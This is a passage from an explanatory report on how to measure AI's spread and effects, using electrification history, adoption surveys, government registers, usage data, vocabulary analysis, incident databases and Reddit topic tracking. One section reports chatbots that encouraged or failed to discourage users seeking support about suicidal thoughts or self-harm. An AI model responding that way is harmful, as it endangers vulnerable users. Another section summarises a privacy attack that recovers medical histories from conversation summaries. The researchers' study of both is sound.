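Horsepower was also a flawed measure of exposure. A motor driving a single machine had to handle that machine's maximum load, so the combined capacity of individual motors was often five to seven times that of one motor driving the same machines as a group. Installed capacity could therefore rise sharply without any increase in the work done. The horsepower totals combine motors that turned old line shafts with motors on individual machines, although the difference mattered a great deal for productivity.

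Some people saw the benefit early. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and enthusiasts may have been the most eager to report, but someone monitoring the change could have tested the claim by comparing reorganised factories with the rest, nearly two decades before the effect appeared in national figures.

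### Electricity at home

Census officials were slower to ask about homes. The 1940 census was the first to ask about home lighting, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and by then 78.7% of occupied homes had electric lights. Even an earlier count of lights would have shown little about how electricity had changed people's daily lives.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that modern appliances had made housework less exhausting without reducing the time women spent on it. The appliances mainly replaced work by men, children and servants, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the book, while standards of cleanliness rose. In Cowan's comparison, a housewife in 1950 produced alone what a housewife in 1850 had needed a staff of three or four to produce.

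National accounts were a poor measure of this change because they include a servant's wages but not the value of a housewife's unpaid work. When a family dismissed its laundress and the wife took over with a washing machine, recorded output fell, even if the clothes were just as clean.

Economists who wanted a figure for housework in 1900 had to reconstruct one, and a widely quoted attempt went wrong. Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' weekly housework fell by about 42 hours between 1900 and 1966. Ramey checked his sources and found that Lebergott had taken a figure of 102 hours a week from a 1917 dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families. That total covered the whole household, including hired help, and the housewives themselves did 56 of those hours. His other source was a set of assumptions by Charlotte Gilman, a social activist who had conducted no study.

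Ramey built a better baseline from time diaries, in which thousands of housewives had recorded their activities between the 1920s and the 1950s. None of the diary studies had a nationally representative sample, so Ramey estimated how housework varied with the number and ages of children and the housewife's education, and used the results to adjust the old averages to better reflect the national population. She found that housewives' work fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and that changes in family size and education could account for the whole decline. Cowan was therefore broadly right about the period in which most homes got electricity and appliances. Between 1965 and 2005, though, housework by all women of working age fell by 12 hours a week.

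Theory could not have settled the question without these data. In Ramey's model, the outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between appliances and household labour, which is the percentage rise in the ratio of appliances to labour when appliances become 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper appliances shift hours from housework to paid work. If it is exactly 1, they leave the division of hours unchanged, and if it is below 1, they shift hours from paid work to housework.

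### Who controlled the power companies

The 1907 census sorted privately run stations by type of owner. Incorporated companies operated 2,555 of the 3,462 stations and produced 98.5% of the output from all privately run stations. The census tables did not show who owned the companies.

Some stations belonged to *holding companies*, firms that buy the shares of other firms and may supervise them. The Census Bureau knowingly left these companies out because it could not tell how much of their capital related to electricity and had trouble getting the information. This was sensible for a table of capital, where including them would have been misleading. But it meant that fewer companies could come to control a growing number of stations without the census showing it.

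The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees competition, took up the question two decades later. *Electric power industry. Control of power companies* (1927), which the FTC produced at the Senate's request, covered how power companies were organised and who owned them. A much larger inquiry began in 1928 and took seven years. By the FTC's account, it produced 96 volumes and focused on holding companies that issued securities on inflated asset values, overcharged the utilities they controlled for services, and adopted financial structures that state regulators could not oversee. Counting generators or kilowatt-hours would not have revealed these practices.

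The FTC says its reports were among the influences on the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the Act broke up holding companies with more than two tiers and required each to become a single integrated system in a limited area.

Concentration had also brought benefits. David and Wright list investment in holding companies among the changes behind the large regional networks, which helped make electricity cheap enough for factories to buy. Investigators in 1928 could have used a record of ownership from 1907 to see how fast control had become concentrated, though it would not have settled whether the benefits were worth the concentration of control. The equivalent for AI would be a regular record of which company supplies the model behind each important service and who owns that company.

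### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has spread faster than electric motors did, though the figures for each measure different things. In 1899, sixteen years after a motor probably first drove factory machinery, electricity supplied less than 5% of factory drive power. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and about two years later more than a third of American adults said in a Gallup survey that they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. The survey counts someone who opened a chatbot once as a user, whereas the share of drive power indicates how much of the work depended on electricity.

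The main cause of the delay in factories also applies less to AI, because a firm can install software without demolishing anything. It may still have to reorganise its jobs to get much benefit. An office that uses a chatbot to write the same memos faster resembles the mill that used a motor to turn its old shafts. The delay could be far shorter than electricity's, but the history of factories doesn't show how much shorter. If AI spreads faster, there will also be less time to record a baseline.

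Another difference is that AI keeps changing after people install it. Electrical equipment changed too. Central stations had 3,539 dynamos of one older direct-current type in 1902 and 1,685 in 1907. But someone had to buy and install each new machine, which left invoices as a record. An AI supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight while keeping the product's name and appearance. Records of exposure to AI should therefore include the model version and date where the supplier discloses them, because a result from 2024 may not describe the product of 2026.

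The comparison can also be used to excuse a technology that never delivers. Historians study electricity because its benefits did arrive. A technology that fails will also show no effect after twenty years, and its promoters could still cite David to argue that the benefits are coming. David himself warned against taking the parallel literally. He and Wright were also uneasy about the growing list of *general purpose technologies*, those with uses across much of the economy, and doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions.

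A monitor can guard against this by stating in advance what evidence should appear during the wait. If AI's benefits depend on reorganised work, then firms that have reorganised should start to outperform similar firms that have only bought the software. If no such difference appeared for several years, that would count against the explanation.

### Building a baseline late

By late 2026 it is too late to record life before AI, but a monitor can still measure people, places and tasks that AI has barely reached. Suppose a council plans to give its housing office an AI assistant next spring. This winter the council can record how long cases take, how often tenants appeal, and how staff decide a fixed set of sample cases, then repeat all three every year. A monitor could do the same with tradespeople who rarely use AI, or with speakers of languages that AI tools handle badly.

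Such groups differ from heavy users in many ways besides their use of AI, so measuring them in 2026 cannot show what heavy users were like in 2021. The measurements are most useful as a baseline for the same people later. Few of these groups will be entirely unexposed to AI, which also limits the comparison.

Text from before 2022 is one of the best remaining records of the past. People wrote it for their own purposes, and researchers can apply a new measure to it decades later, as they did with conference papers going back to 1982. Useful collections include student essays, letters to local newspapers, court filings and replies from customer service departments. Archivists should keep unaltered copies with evidence of their dates, and record who wrote them where privacy allows. The 2022 cut-off suits chatbots and other systems that generate text, but it is much too late for recommender systems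 or navigation apps, which were in wide use years earlier. Even text from 2021 may have passed through machine translation or a grammar checker.

Past test scores are another source, especially where the question papers survive. Examiners may change the difficulty or the grade boundaries from year to year, so a steady pass rate can hide a change in skill. A school that has kept its 2019 papers could set the same questions now, under the same conditions and without AI, leaving out topics it no longer teaches. The baseline should also include years before 2020, because pandemic school closures affected scores just before chatbots arrived.

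The records that survive will rarely represent everybody, so the adjustment Ramey made for housewives applies here too. Suppose a firm finds old results from a skills test on which experienced staff averaged 90 and new staff averaged 70. Four-fifths of those tested were experienced, so the overall average was 86. If the firm's staff today are half experienced and half new, it should reweight the old results to match, which gives 80. A new average of 80 would then mean no change in skill, but comparing it with the unadjusted 86 would wrongly suggest a six-point decline.

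## Finding where AI is in use

Researchers with a good baseline still have to find out who has started using AI, because they measure its effects by comparing people with more exposure to people with less. Mistakes about exposure shrink the measured difference. Suppose AI raises a firm's output per worker by 10%, and a survey divides firms into users and non-users. If 40% of the self-described non-users run AI inside software they bought, their group's average already includes four points of the gain. The survey will then show a gap of only six points, which underestimates the effect by two-fifths. A researcher who knew about the 40% could correct this by dividing six by 0.6.

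Exposure becomes harder to measure as companies build AI into other products. Gallup's survey showed that most people who use such products don't report using AI. People also tend to stop applying the term "AI" to techniques that work reliably (the *AI effect*). *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out how federal agencies should list their AI. It includes unlocking a phone with one's face and planning a route with a map app, which few officials would think to mention.

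There are four main ways to look for AI, and they have different blind spots.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms and people | How many say they use AI, and for what | Embedded AI that respondents do not recognise |
| Public registers | Named systems in government, sometimes before launch | Most private firms; ordinary office software |
| Usage data | What people ask chatbots to do | Rival companies' systems; much business use; AI that isn't a chatbot |
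| Traces in text | How far LLMs have spread through published writing | Any use that leaves no text |

### Asking firms and people

In the United States, 19.8% of firms were using AI as of 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance. The figures come from a nationally representative survey, run every two weeks, in which the Bureau asks whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The Bureau broadened the question's wording in November 2025, so earlier figures aren't comparable.

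The national rate gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The 32% includes everyone at an adopting firm, even people whose work AI hasn't touched, so it isn't the share of workers who used AI. Among the adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. Someone studying AI's effects on workers needs to know which functions these were, since data from a firm that uses AI only in sales is little help in understanding how AI affects accountants.

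The person filling in the form must also know what the firm's software does. A manager whose payment service screens transactions with machine learning could honestly answer that the firm uses no AI. Gallup's approach of asking about particular products avoids some of this problem, but researchers have to keep the product list up to date. Neither approach helps much with people who are subject to AI without using it, such as a tenant whose application was ranked by a landlord's software.

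Firms' stated plans seem to predict their use of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms surveyed at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched this. Monitors could therefore use the survey question about plans to choose which industries to measure now, so that they have a baseline from before AI is adopted.

### Registers of government systems

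Governments have begun to publish lists of the AI they use, which avoids relying on anyone's memory. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, the data behind it and its effect on decisions. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The standard became mandatory across central government in 2024. *AI as Infrastructure* (Thompson, 2026) reports that there were still only 59 records by May 2025. The total has since reached at least 125.

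Nobody knows how complete the register is. Departments look for their own tools and publish what they find, so, as Thompson points out, there is no independent count to compare it with. A researcher could estimate the total from the overlap between two lists, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose a search of government contracts found 80 tools within the standard's scope, and 40 of them had records. That would suggest the register covers about half of all tools, so its 125 records would imply a total of around 250. This estimate assumes that tools with public contracts are no more likely than others to have records. If they are more likely, the true total is higher.

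British records can also be published late. The Department for Work and Pensions receives about 25,000 letters a day that don't fit any standard form. One AI tool sorts them by theme and another looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, for example through domestic violence or thoughts of suicide. The department published its record in November 2025, when the system was already running. Thompson thinks the tool is probably a good idea, but the process doesn't require a department to publish a record before it starts using a system. An outside researcher who learned of this one from the register had already missed the chance to measure how long such letters waited before it was in use.

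The American federal inventory is more timely because OMB requires agencies to list systems they are still developing or buying, as well as those in pilot, in operation or recently retired. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed. A monitor could use those entries to choose where to record a baseline.

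The inventory is a much weaker measure of growth. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise because it starts from a lower total for 2024. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had seen no major change, and that it had begun to include research and development it hadn't reported before. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the 69% rise to about 50%, and some of that may also come from better reporting.

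The biggest gap is embedded AI. OMB considers it "impracticable" to itemise every use of AI in commercial software, so agencies may report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, sorting email, transcribing meetings and writing code. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a chatbot. A deployment that large can take up one line of an agency's inventory, while a pilot with a handful of users may have a full entry. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories.

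Agencies must still list each "high-impact" use individually, even when the AI is a commercial product. But the label applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, and agencies judge this themselves. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed the higher-risk label from 32 uses that Brookings could match across the two years, including FBI software that helps triage threats. Over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. GAO, the federal audit office, had earlier told fifteen agencies to bring their inventories up to standard.

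The European Union's database should eventually cover private suppliers, because the AI Act of 2024 requires companies to register "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, before putting them on the market. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that negotiators restored mandatory registration in a deal in May 2026. The amended Act postpones the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so it is too early to judge how complete the database will be. The Act also requires public authorities, but not private employers, to register their use of these systems, so the public will be able to see that a hiring tool is for sale in Europe but not which firms use it.

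### What AI companies can see

*Usage data* are records, held by AI companies, of what people do with their systems. They capture behaviour that people forget or don't mention in surveys, but they also contain medical worries, business secrets and much else that users would not want a researcher to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, summarises conversations without having staff read them:

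1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again leaving out private details.
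5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.

The system then arranges the groups from broad ones, such as writing assistance, to narrow ones, such as help with a dark comedy. Analysts see only these groups and their statistics. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

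Anthropic uses this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions used seven-day samples. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This expected increase is a useful check that the method detects real changes in what people do. About 93% of conversations produced something the classifier could identify, most often explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) or guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

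OpenAI's study of its own chatbot, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), also used automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts by topic, purpose and whether they were for work. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. According to the blog post *How Are We Really Using AI?* (2025), 67% of the writing tasks involved changing existing text. The two companies counted different things at different times, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, someone would probably conclude from Claude's records alone that AI is mostly used for work, and from ChatGPT's alone that it is mostly used for other things.

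Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers, which lets researchers compare how people use AI with what they expect from it. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women.

Chatbot records also show very little embedded AI. The 2024 Clio study left out business customers and developers who connect their own software to Claude. The June report includes some of that software traffic, but a request from an insurer's system may not identify whose claim the insurer is deciding. The records also omit companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, and credit-scoring models, which don't produce conversations.

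### Privacy and selective publication

Clio's protections reduce the risk of exposing someone, but without a mathematical guarantee. The best-known such guarantee, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to written summaries, so they relied on several imperfect layers of protection and on testing. They found no private information in the final output from 5,000 conversations.

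In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that a determined attacker might do better than those tests suggested. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and was almost never wrong when confident. The proportion fell as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described possible remedies, including better filtering and restricted access, but questioned how practical the attack would be. Auditors from Imperial College London later failed to identify any user in data that Anthropic had prepared for outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a weaker attacker than theirs.

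The attack is a good reason to publish less detail, though it did not touch Anthropic's live system or any real patient and so is not evidence that anyone's secrets have leaked. Much of the risk comes from free-form summaries that a model writes about small groups of conversations. To track exposure, a monitor mainly needs counts in categories fixed beforehand, such as the share of conversations about tax in each country, and differential privacy works well for counts. Relying on these counts would mean losing some of Clio's ability to find uses that nobody had thought to look for.

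Companies also choose what to publish. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform meant to fill that gap by analysing real conversations with AI. But public collections are also biased, because they contain more casual use than the companies' records do.

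Anthropic has partly answered this objection. In August, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. They ran them through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but otherwise left the researchers free to publish. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

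The researchers still depended on the company. Anthropic chose the partners, and according to its appendix, the samples again left out business customers. Nobody could read the conversations to check whether the model had classified them correctly. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. Outside researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that had worked well there failed on Claude's data. A regulator could measure how often the model misclassifies conversations if it had the right to draw its own sample and to have a few trusted people read some of it with users' consent.

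### Traces in published text

A monitor can also look for exposure to AI in what people write, without help from an AI company. Counting uses of the word "delve" soon stopped working. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues developed a more careful method, modelled on studies of excess deaths, in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024). Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues compared word frequencies in the same way, using over 14 million biomedical abstracts.

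For each word, they projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and compared it with the actual share of abstracts containing the word. The share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected. If LLMs caused the whole excess, they must have helped with at least 4.5% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contained any of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11%.

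Words become more or less popular for many reasons, so the researchers also examined earlier surges. During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new writing tool would explain a surge in style words, which no new disease or research topic would.

The minimum is too low, because some abstracts written with an LLM would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let *q* be the share of all papers that contain a word, *h* the share among papers written without an LLM, *m* the share among papers written with one, and *β* the proportion of papers written with one. Then

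*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, and so *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Researchers can observe *q* and estimate *h* from the years before ChatGPT. They can't observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Dividing the gap of 0.17 by 0.67 gives 0.25, so LLMs had helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts.

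Holzwarth and colleagues then combined many such words. If nearly every paper written with an LLM contains at least one of them, *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true figure. They applied this to the full text of almost 1.2 million papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance, up from 52% for all of 2024. A paper counts even if its authors used an LLM for only one section, so these figures estimate the share of papers with some LLM help, not the share of text that LLMs wrote. In passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, the estimate for December 2025 was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

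The method depends on estimating how people would write without LLMs, which gets harder every year. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have started to use LLMs' vocabulary in speech. If ordinary writers had come to use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of the predicted 33%, the minimum would fall from 25% to 17%. When authors remove telltale words, on the other hand, the estimate becomes too low. Companies also keep replacing their models, and a new model may favour different words, so a list compiled in 2024 will miss more and more. Researchers can update the list, but eventually LLMs may have influenced every writer's style, and the trend from before 2022 will be too old to extend.

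### Combining the methods for biomedical research

Biomedical research is a good field for trying all four methods because it has plenty of published text and researchers have surveyed its authors. A survey by the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of researchers used LLMs for help with writing in mid-2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 77% of papers from 2025 as a whole showed signs of such use. The figure for papers should be somewhat higher, since a paper usually has several authors and only one of them needs to have used an LLM. Survey respondents may hide their use, and the word counts depend on an old trend. Because these faults are different, the rough agreement between the two results is better evidence than either result alone.

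Both measure writing, which may not be the most important use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An LLM that chooses a statistical test leaves no distinctive vocabulary in the paper. A monitor worried about the reliability of findings would need to ask authors separately whether they used AI for analysis, or have journals require them to declare it.

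Registers add little about the researchers' own use of AI, because OMB generally exempts basic and applied research from the federal inventory. But they can reveal AI that other people use on researchers. FedScoop found that an agency for children and families within the US health department uses AI to look for grants that conflict with the president's executive orders on diversity. If a medical research funder used a similar tool, every applicant would be exposed to AI, including those who had never used a chatbot, and neither surveys of authors nor studies of their prose would detect it.

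With these sources, a monitor could build a table with a row for each field and year, and separate columns for AI in writing, in analysis and in funding decisions. Combining the columns into a single score would hide differences between the three uses, which could have quite different effects. Where two methods disagree about the same column, the monitor should find out why before using either. Large gaps between countries need checking too. In 2025, the vocabulary method gave estimates of LLM use of 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the United Kingdom. Korean authors may use LLMs three times as much, or, as Kobak and colleagues suggest, native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting words that LLMs overuse. Surveying authors in both countries with the same questions would help to show which explanation is right. If British authors reported nearly as much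 use as Korean ones, the monitor should stop comparing countries by vocabulary and compare fields within each country instead.

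## Picking up early signs from users and incident reports

The first public signs that something is going wrong where people use AI usually come from journalists who report a particular case or users who describe their own experience online. These signs can appear long before official statistics show a trend, but they overrepresent the problems people find worth reporting.

### What counts as an incident

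The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures and misuse, built mostly from news stories that anyone can submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Before creating an entry, an editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped cause it, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. A voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk stops at the last moment counts as a near miss. A wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody relied on usually doesn't count.

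The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm has occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated news. The software adds further articles to an entry for four days, and later ones are likely to end up in a separate entry. This suits a crash or a fraud, but a change that takes years has no obvious day on which to start the four-day window.

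Both collections depend on what journalists cover. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a count can rise because each use of AI has become more harmful, because people use AI more, or because journalists report a larger share of the harm. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, attributes part of the increase to closer media scrutiny. The subjects journalists cover also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage while others came and went or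 declined.

News reports can also be slow. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They tried to correct incident counts for delay, distance driven and media attention, and concluded that no such model could determine the level of risk by itself. They recommend that experts use the corrected figures to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

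Companies could supply better records, since they know their own systems and see failures that the press never reports. But a written record of harm is useful to anyone who wants to sue, and the AI Incident Database cites this as a reason companies don't contribute more.

### Why thinly spread harm produces no incident

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through AI screening software, and an unnoticed fault lowers each applicant's chance of being hired from 5% to 4%. The employers hire 400 people instead of 500. Nobody can tell which 100 applicants missed out because of the fault, since the other 9,500 who were rejected would have been rejected anyway.

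An editor decides whether AI caused a harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For any one of the 9,600 rejected applicants, it probably would have, because the chance that the fault caused the rejection is only about 1% (100 out of 9,600). Every case therefore fails the test, although the total harm is large and certain. An incident database will miss this diffuse effect even if every applicant contacts a journalist.

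Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude, by default, aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events. A study that reports a pattern without individual cases goes into a separate category, "issues". This is reasonable for a database meant to help people avoid repeating specific failures, since an entry without an event is hard to compare with the others. In practice, the editors have been more flexible. In 2024, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that they did index some harms to society as a whole, though they called these perhaps the hardest to analyse.

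Harm that lasts for years can be hard to record as an incident, even when the people harmed are identifiable. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm had entered the process, and it was just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many children had gone into foster care.

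The OECD's monitor picks up slow changes, but only when someone publishes news about them. The OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's live page, listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. One of the newest, filed as a hazard and dated 10 November, was a warning by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Another was a survey in which 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them back. Because the entries are dated by news coverage, a graph of them would show when people talked about job losses rather than when the losses happened.

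Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count of incidents can differ from the harm it is meant to measure. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage either. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general warnings.

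The researchers then estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations seeking this support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

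Someone who relied on the incident entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation, while total harm grew because many more people used them. The estimates are rough, since the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The totals are probably too high, because the response rates come from conversations that OpenAI had described as challenging. The researchers put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. For harm that is too diffuse or private to report, they recommend surveys and data from the companies.

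### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People often use social media to describe experiences that would never make the news. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. The dataset contains 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025, excluding very short posts and those with fewer than two comments.

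The researchers wanted to find effects that nobody had predicted, so they did not choose the topics in advance. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that reconstructs each list by combining a few learned patterns. The network could learn 128 patterns but use only four for any one post. To reconstruct the posts accurately under that limit, it had to learn patterns that many posts shared, and these often corresponded to recognisable topics, such as login problems or songwriting.

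A language model then described each ingredient. Dai and colleagues set aside 42 ingredients, including generic phrases and image generation, and had the model label every post for the remaining 86 topics. Two older methods of grouping text found largely the same topics, so the results don't depend much on the choice of network.

Two of the topics concerned emotions. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feelings of attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The two topics mostly appeared in different posts by different people. Only 364 posts had both labels, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

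Dai and colleagues estimated when the increases began by fitting a line to each topic's share of posts and letting it bend on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half of them. Both topics' shares began to rise when GPT-4o, a new ChatGPT model, was released on 13 May 2024.

The timing is suggestive, but Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April 2024, and the method could not have placed the bend there because the feature's release was not among the twelve dates. More users may also have wanted emotional support for reasons unrelated to the model.

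### How the alert rule works

Dai and colleagues also designed a method, PuLSE, that could have followed the forum day by day. It checks whether the current list of topics still describes new posts well, and if not, it builds a new list from all the posts so far. On the Reddit data, it built a new list three times in almost three years. It also tests whether particular topics have become more than 5% more frequent than in the past.

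An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for daily monitoring. Someone who repeats it every morning gives chance a new opportunity each time, and will eventually get a false alarm. PuLSE instead keeps a running score for each topic, which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the topic has grown. The score starts at 1, and each day the software updates it:

new score = old score × [1 + *λ*(*x* − 1.05*p*)]

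Here *x* is the topic's share of today's posts, *p* is its past share, and *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The software sets *λ* from earlier days' results.

Suppose a topic used to make up 4% of posts, the cut-off is 4.2%, and the bet is always 1. If the topic's share is 5.2% one day and 3.2% the next, its average equals the cut-off. The score is multiplied by 1.01 and then by 0.99, which takes it from 1 to 0.9999, so ordinary ups and downs don't make it grow. But if the share rises to 6.2% and stays there, the score grows by 2% a day and passes 10 on day 117.

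The number 10 comes from the permitted false-alarm rate. If a topic has not grown beyond the cut-off, its score does not increase on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. This limit holds for the whole monitoring period, however long, so the monitor can check every day.

Tracking more topics creates more chances for a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues divide the 10% among the topics. If three topics share it equally, each gets 3.3% and needs a score of 30. In the example, that delays the alert from day 117 to day 172. With 64 topics, each needs a score of 640, and the alert comes on day 327. A monitor who was especially worried about therapy could instead give it half of the 10%, which would lower its required score to 20, and divide the rest among the other topics.

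In the real data, dividing the rate cost less time, because posts about therapy continued to increase and the score grew faster and faster. These are the results for a topic described as emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant, with testing from the day of GPT-4o's release:

| Topics tracked | False-alarm rate for each | Score needed | Date of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 20 October 2024 |
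| 3 | 3.3% | 30 | 29 October 2024 |
| 5 | 2% | 50 | 4 November 2024 |
| 10 | 1% | 100 | 13 November 2024 |
| 64 | 0.16% | 640 | 16 December 2024 |

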